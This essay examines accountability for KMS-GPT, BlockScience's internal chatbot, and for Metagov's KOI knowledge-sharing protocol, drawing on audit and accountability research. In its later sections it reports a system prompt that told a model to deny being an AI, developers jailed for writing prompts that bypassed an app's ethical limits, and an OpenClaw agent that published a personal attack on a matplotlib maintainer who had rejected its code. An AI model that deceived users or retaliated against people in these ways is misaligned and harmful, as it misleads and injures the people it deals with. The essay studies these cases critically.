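Nabben's best defence is that BlockScience excluded client material and confined the bot's outputs to internal testing. A complaints panel for clients would have been excessive for a chatbot that ran on one engineer's laptop. Her entry also includes the words "at this stage", which leaves room to add clients later.

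This defence is weaker for OpenAI, because even internal testing sent text to an outside company. It also assumes that the exclusion of client material never fails, but people would need the map most if it did. Two extra rows could fix this. One could cover suppliers and what they may keep, and the other could cover people whose information might be in the data and name whoever has to tell them about a leak.

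### Audits of the layers around a model

Researchers who study AI audits have reached a similar view of the system from the technical side. In *Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 workshop paper, Neumann and Singh argue that auditors usually test either the base model or the finished application and miss the "middle layers". These include memory, knowledge bases, safety filters and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model).

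One example is a mental health chatbot. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. The chatbot's memory adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, which activate its guidelines for workplace counselling, and a safety filter then escalates the case as potential burnout. Testing the model would show that it can recognise distress, and testing the application would show the help it finally offered, but neither test would show how a remark about a stressful moment became a high-priority case. The fee was leaked in a similar way, through the combination of a wrongly shared recording, an accurate search and an open channel.

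Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, add that typically no single party can see or control all the components. BlockScience could see and control more than most, because it ran nearly everything except the model. But Nabben's map has no rows for the bot's memory, its search settings or any standing instructions, though changing any of these could change its answers. A list of parts also can't show how the parts affect one another. An auditor would have to follow individual questions through the whole system to find that out.

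Neumann and Singh propose research on this but report no such audit. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited one layer, the system prompt, by examining 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products. Almost every product had at least one instruction that protected users, but roughly 40% had at least one that worked against them. For example, one prompt included an instruction never to say the model was an AI language model.

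Unlike a map of responsibilities, an audit like this can find a bad instruction. The map becomes useful afterwards, when somebody has to explain the instruction and change it. Lin and colleagues also describe two developers who faced consequences for their part in a middle layer. A Shanghai court sentenced them to prison after finding that they had written system prompts to get around the ethical limits of their AI companion app.

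## The follow-up at Metagov and the paper's reception

Nabben could fill in most of her map because BlockScience ran nearly everything on it except the model. She argues that the "web of accountabilities" was manageable at a small private firm with clear objectives and an obvious authority, but she doubts that this would carry over to a larger setting. There, several organisations with different aims would have to agree on a purpose, and people with questions would be further from anyone who could answer them. She therefore favours local systems that a group builds for its own purposes, and appeals to subsidiarity, the principle of governing at the most local level.

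This prediction conflates size with clarity of authority. A bank with 50,000 staff may have a clearer chain of command than five volunteers who share a server. If clear authority made the difference at BlockScience, then "keep it small" is the wrong lesson, and an organisation would do better to settle who makes decisions.

Nabben ends the paper by announcing a case that could help separate the two. She reports that the next step was for an open research collective to deploy and govern its own version, after which the two organisations' models would interact. She also warns that it would be very difficult to extend the lessons to "unbounded, global forums". Two friendly groups are a long way from a global forum, but linking their models is a step in that direction.

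### From KMS-GPT to KOI Pond

The collective was Metagov, a non-profit research network on online governance. BlockScience's *Welcome to the KOI project!*, the introduction to its index of code, divides the technology into three versions. The first was BlockScience's own knowledge management system, with KMS-GPT as its Slack bot. The second was Metagov's KOI Pond, with a chatbot called KOI-GPT and software for collecting Slack messages. Its developers built storage and search into a single program, which BlockScience describes as not very composable, meaning other groups could not easily reuse its parts. The third version, led by BlockScience and RMIT University in Melbourne, replaced that program with a network of separate nodes.

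Metagov differs from BlockScience in ways that bear on Nabben's claim. It has an executive director, and research directors with grant-funded projects, but people join its Slack by filling in a survey, and a code of conduct guides what they do there. BlockScience could call an employee to a review meeting for misusing the bot, whereas a volunteer who misuses Metagov's bot can leave. Metagov's funders are also additional accountability forums, since a funder can ask how its grant was used. BlockScience paid for KMS-GPT itself, while Metagov thanks some 25 funders, from the US National Science Foundation to blockchain projects.

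Metagov also had a practical reason to want the technology. *Developing a Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure* (Bruns, 2025) contains notes on a talk by Brooke Ann Coco, an RMIT doctoral researcher who studies Metagov. According to Coco, the network's information was scattered across the several platforms it used. An earlier initiative, Govbase, had outgrown its technology and turned into a "data swamp", partly because looking after the data was nobody's dedicated job. The group working on Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure (KOI) was therefore writing guidelines for a data commons.

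Govbase provides limited evidence on whether size or authority matters more. Metagov was hardly a global forum, yet its data still became unusable in daily practice because it had no steward. At BlockScience, everyone knew to ask Orion Reed. This fits the view that having a named person matters more than having a small organisation, although Govbase's problem was a disordered dataset, and nobody was trying to hold an AI system to account.

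### How knowledge moves between nodes

KOI leaves documents where they are and gives each one a reference identifier (RID), which works like a library call number. Rennie and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that anyone with a document's RID can use it to request the document, but the RID does not reveal its contents. A node is a program that manages RIDs and documents for some part of the network, such as one organisation's Slack.

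Suppose Metagov writes a summary of a seminar and BlockScience has subscribed to such summaries. Under BlockScience's *KOI-net Protocol Specification Draft v1.0*, Metagov's node sends a "new" signal with the summary's identifier. It may add a timestamp and a hash, a short string that is computed from the text and changes if anyone edits the text. BlockScience's node can then decide whether to request the contents. Metagov's node checks the requester's identity and decides whether to send them. It later sends "update" if somebody corrects the summary, or "forget" if Metagov withdraws it.

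The specification governs only this exchange. Each organisation sets its own rules inside its node, so Metagov could let every member query the summary while BlockScience kept it from its chatbot. Neither has to adopt the other's database or vocabulary. This design implements Nabben's preference for local control and addresses part of her worry about scale, because groups can share knowledge without first agreeing on everything.

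It also helps establish who did what. Each node signs its messages with a private cryptographic key, so the recipient can check which node sent them. The signature identifies only the node, so someone would still need a map like Nabben's to find out who was responsible for that node.

The "forget" signal is the weak point. BlockScience stresses that signals are "messages, not operations", and that each node determines its own response. The simplest node design deletes its copy on receiving "forget", but the protocol doesn't require this. The reply to a signal broadcast directly from one node to another has an empty body, so Metagov would get no confirmation that BlockScience had deleted the summary. Metagov could query BlockScience's node for what it still held, but the node may omit items depending on who sent the query. Metagov would have to rely on trust or a contract, much as BlockScience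 relied on OpenAI's terms.

KOI deliberately doesn't let one organisation delete files on another's computers, because that would destroy the independence the protocol is supposed to protect. Organisations sharing knowledge this way therefore still need an agreement about deletion and some way of checking whether the other side has kept to it.

### A contributor withdraws a Slack post

The best evidence of "forget" working comes from Metagov. A contributor there had approved a Slack post for an ethnographic dataset through Telescope, the tool for requesting authors' permission. Shortly afterwards, the contributor changed their mind, returned to the bot's private message and selected "Revoke". According to Rennie and colleagues, this sent a deletion signal through the network, and the post disappeared from the ethnographer's files in Obsidian, a note-taking program.

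The post's identifier stayed in the system, preserving the context around it and a record of the deletion. The post itself also stayed in Metagov's Slack discussion, so the contributor had withdrawn it only as research data, and members with access to that conversation could still read it.

At Metagov, an ordinary participant changed the data with one click. Nabben's account of BlockScience has nothing quite like this. Staff there could comment on the policy or suggest features, but an engineer had to change the data. The record of the deletion also helps with accountability. A university ethics committee requires consent and can question the researchers about it. The researchers could use the record to show that they had acted on a withdrawal, without having to produce the post.

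However, this was an easy case. RMIT's researchers and Metagov are formally separate, but Ellie Rennie, the paper's lead author, is also a research director at Metagov, and Luke Miller, who leads Telescope's technical development, works for both BlockScience and Metagov. The researchers wanted the deletion to work, whereas a commercial partner with a use for the post might have configured its node to keep it. The post was also withdrawn from a research dataset rather than a chatbot, and Rennie and colleagues do not report anyone withdrawing a post from KOI-GPT. If a model had already used the post in an answer and someone had copied that answer elsewhere, the signal might not have reached the copy.

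Rennie and colleagues argue more broadly that organisations should pay less attention to the "human in the loop", a person who approves or checks what an automated system does. They draw on the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein and on empirical studies in which human oversight rarely corrected algorithmic bias. They want people to "build the loop" instead, by deciding in advance what a system may know, who may use it and how the rules apply. This departs somewhat from Nabben's 2024 conclusion, which relied on a person explaining the system afterwards. The consent button shows the appeal of building the loop, since it worked without anybody having to notice a problem and call a meeting. But someone still has to answer for how the button works, and Rennie and colleagues write that their approach is "not an answer to questions of liability or regulation".

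In a footnote, Rennie and colleagues also concede a limit on local control. Metagov's early version connected an OpenAI model to its KOI node, and such a model's answers still reflect OpenAI's training and rules. The same was true of BlockScience's KMS-GPT. Rennie and colleagues point out that a group can avoid relying on OpenAI by connecting another model, including one it develops itself. For most groups, though, the realistic alternative is another company's model, which would reflect that company's training. If a group ran an open-weight model on its own server, its questions and documents would at least stay there.

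### KOI since then

Coco's research is the obvious source on how Metagov has governed its version. The ADM+S Centre's *Brooke Coco presents research in USA and visits partner organisation Cornell Tech* (2026) describes Metagov as the primary field site of her doctorate and says her ethnography is part of KOI's development. At an anthropology meeting in New Orleans in late 2025, she argued that KOI gives communities more collective control over how they manage and share knowledge. She also discussed plans to return annotated research material to Metagov's knowledge base, where it could prompt new work.

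Coco is an insider, as Nabben was, so the follow-up has the same weakness as the original study. She co-wrote the 2026 paper, and her CASTAC profile, *Brooke Ann Coco*, lists her as a research contributor at Metagov. Neither account of her talks includes user numbers for KOI or an example of Metagov disciplining anyone over it.

The software is more developed than the evidence about its use. In August 2026 its developers released version 2.1.2 of *KOI-net*, a Python toolkit for building nodes. Other groups have also adopted the protocol. In September 2025 Regen Network reported in its *KOI Research Repository* that it had a complete working system, from the programs that collect information to the AI agents that use it. That is a developer's statement about whether the parts connect, and outsiders can't learn from it who is accountable for what the agents do.

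By August 2025, Metagov had "temporarily paused" its community calls about KOI, but work on KOI evidently continued. Coco met a KOI project manager in New York later that year, and in March 2026 Metagov had at least two repositories for KOI nodes on its GitHub page. But none of these sources describes the chatbots of BlockScience and Metagov exchanging knowledge, the step Nabben had announced, so her own project has left her prediction about several organisations largely untested.

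### A healthcare programme with several agencies

A 2025 interpretive study from outside the project examined a comparable case, in which a healthcare transformation programme involving several agencies added an LLM to its data analysis. The study presents three episodes, called the lost escalation, the silent alert and the divergent glossary. In each, the LLM's explanations failed where the data held no record of social commitments, such as who had taken on a role or promised to act.

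For example, a hypothetical database might show that a nurse reported a problem on Monday and a manager opened the report on Tuesday. If the manager had promised over the phone to deal with it, the database would not contain the promise. If asked why nothing happened, an LLM could list the two events but couldn't identify who had broken their word.

This supports Nabben's expectation that accountability gets harder across organisations, but it suggests a more specific reason. BlockScience didn't record every commitment either, but its Operations Council could ask Reed, who remembered what he had done. When several agencies are involved, the person who remembers may work somewhere else, or nobody may know who that person is. Accountability perhaps looked manageable at BlockScience in large part because small organisations can get by on memory.

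KOI would only partly help. A node could share a written commitment like any other document, and use an "update" signal to notify other agencies when it changed. But somebody would have to write the commitment down first. If the divergent glossary was, as its name suggests, a case of agencies using the same terms differently, KOI would not solve that problem, because it is designed to let each organisation keep its own definitions.

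### Responses to the 2024 paper

Nabben's paper appears to have drawn few published responses. The journal's page for it has no reader comments, and even her own 2026 paper with Rennie does not list it as a reference. One paper by other researchers, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), does cite it. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society accepted that paper for its October meeting in Malmö.

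Nguyen and colleagues cite Nabben, together with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, for the view that the configuration of actors, systems and institutions, rather than the technology alone, constitutes unaccountability. This is a fair extension of Nabben's argument, although she writes mainly about how people can achieve accountability. Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that in some configurations accountability is impossible however hard people try, because no one is available to explain the conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. Most research, they say, by contrast treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

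Nguyen and colleagues base their reasoning on the philosopher John Searle's account of institutions. Someone may know more about a company than its directors do and still not be a director, because only the institution's rules can give a person that status. They think being accountable is the same kind of status. A chatbot cannot be sued or feel remorse, so it cannot fill the role even if the rules assign it that status, and making it more accurate won't change this.

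To find out which conditions produce this result, the researchers analysed 15 papers, then reread 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. The researchers identified 20 conditions and turned each into a diagnostic question. Two came only from the interviews. One of these was that people who build AI systems may not know that relevant professional standards exist.

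They tested the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. Much of the evidence came from one incident, in which an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several sites under an identity that could pass for human, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

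A count of 17 conditions can't establish that accountability is impossible. Some of the conditions, such as an AI system's lack of legal personhood, apply to almost every AI system in use. KMS-GPT would have met several of them, since nobody at BlockScience could see inside OpenAI's closed model and the two companies shared responsibility, but the Operations Council could still question Reed and have the bot switched off. Nguyen and colleagues call the questions starting points rather than exhaustive assessments, and they worked from three public sources on OpenClaw without interviewing its operators.

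They also claim only that no effort at accountability can succeed while the configuration persists, and they accept that changing it may make accountability possible. Nabben could agree with that, since her main point is that people choose these arrangements and can change them. In the OpenClaw case, a rule that every agent must have a registered operator would have given the maintainer someone to question. The remaining disagreement is about who can make the change. At BlockScience, the people who ran the chatbot could also rewrite its rules. The matplotlib maintainer had no such power over OpenClaw, and a map of the system without the operator's name would not have given it to him.
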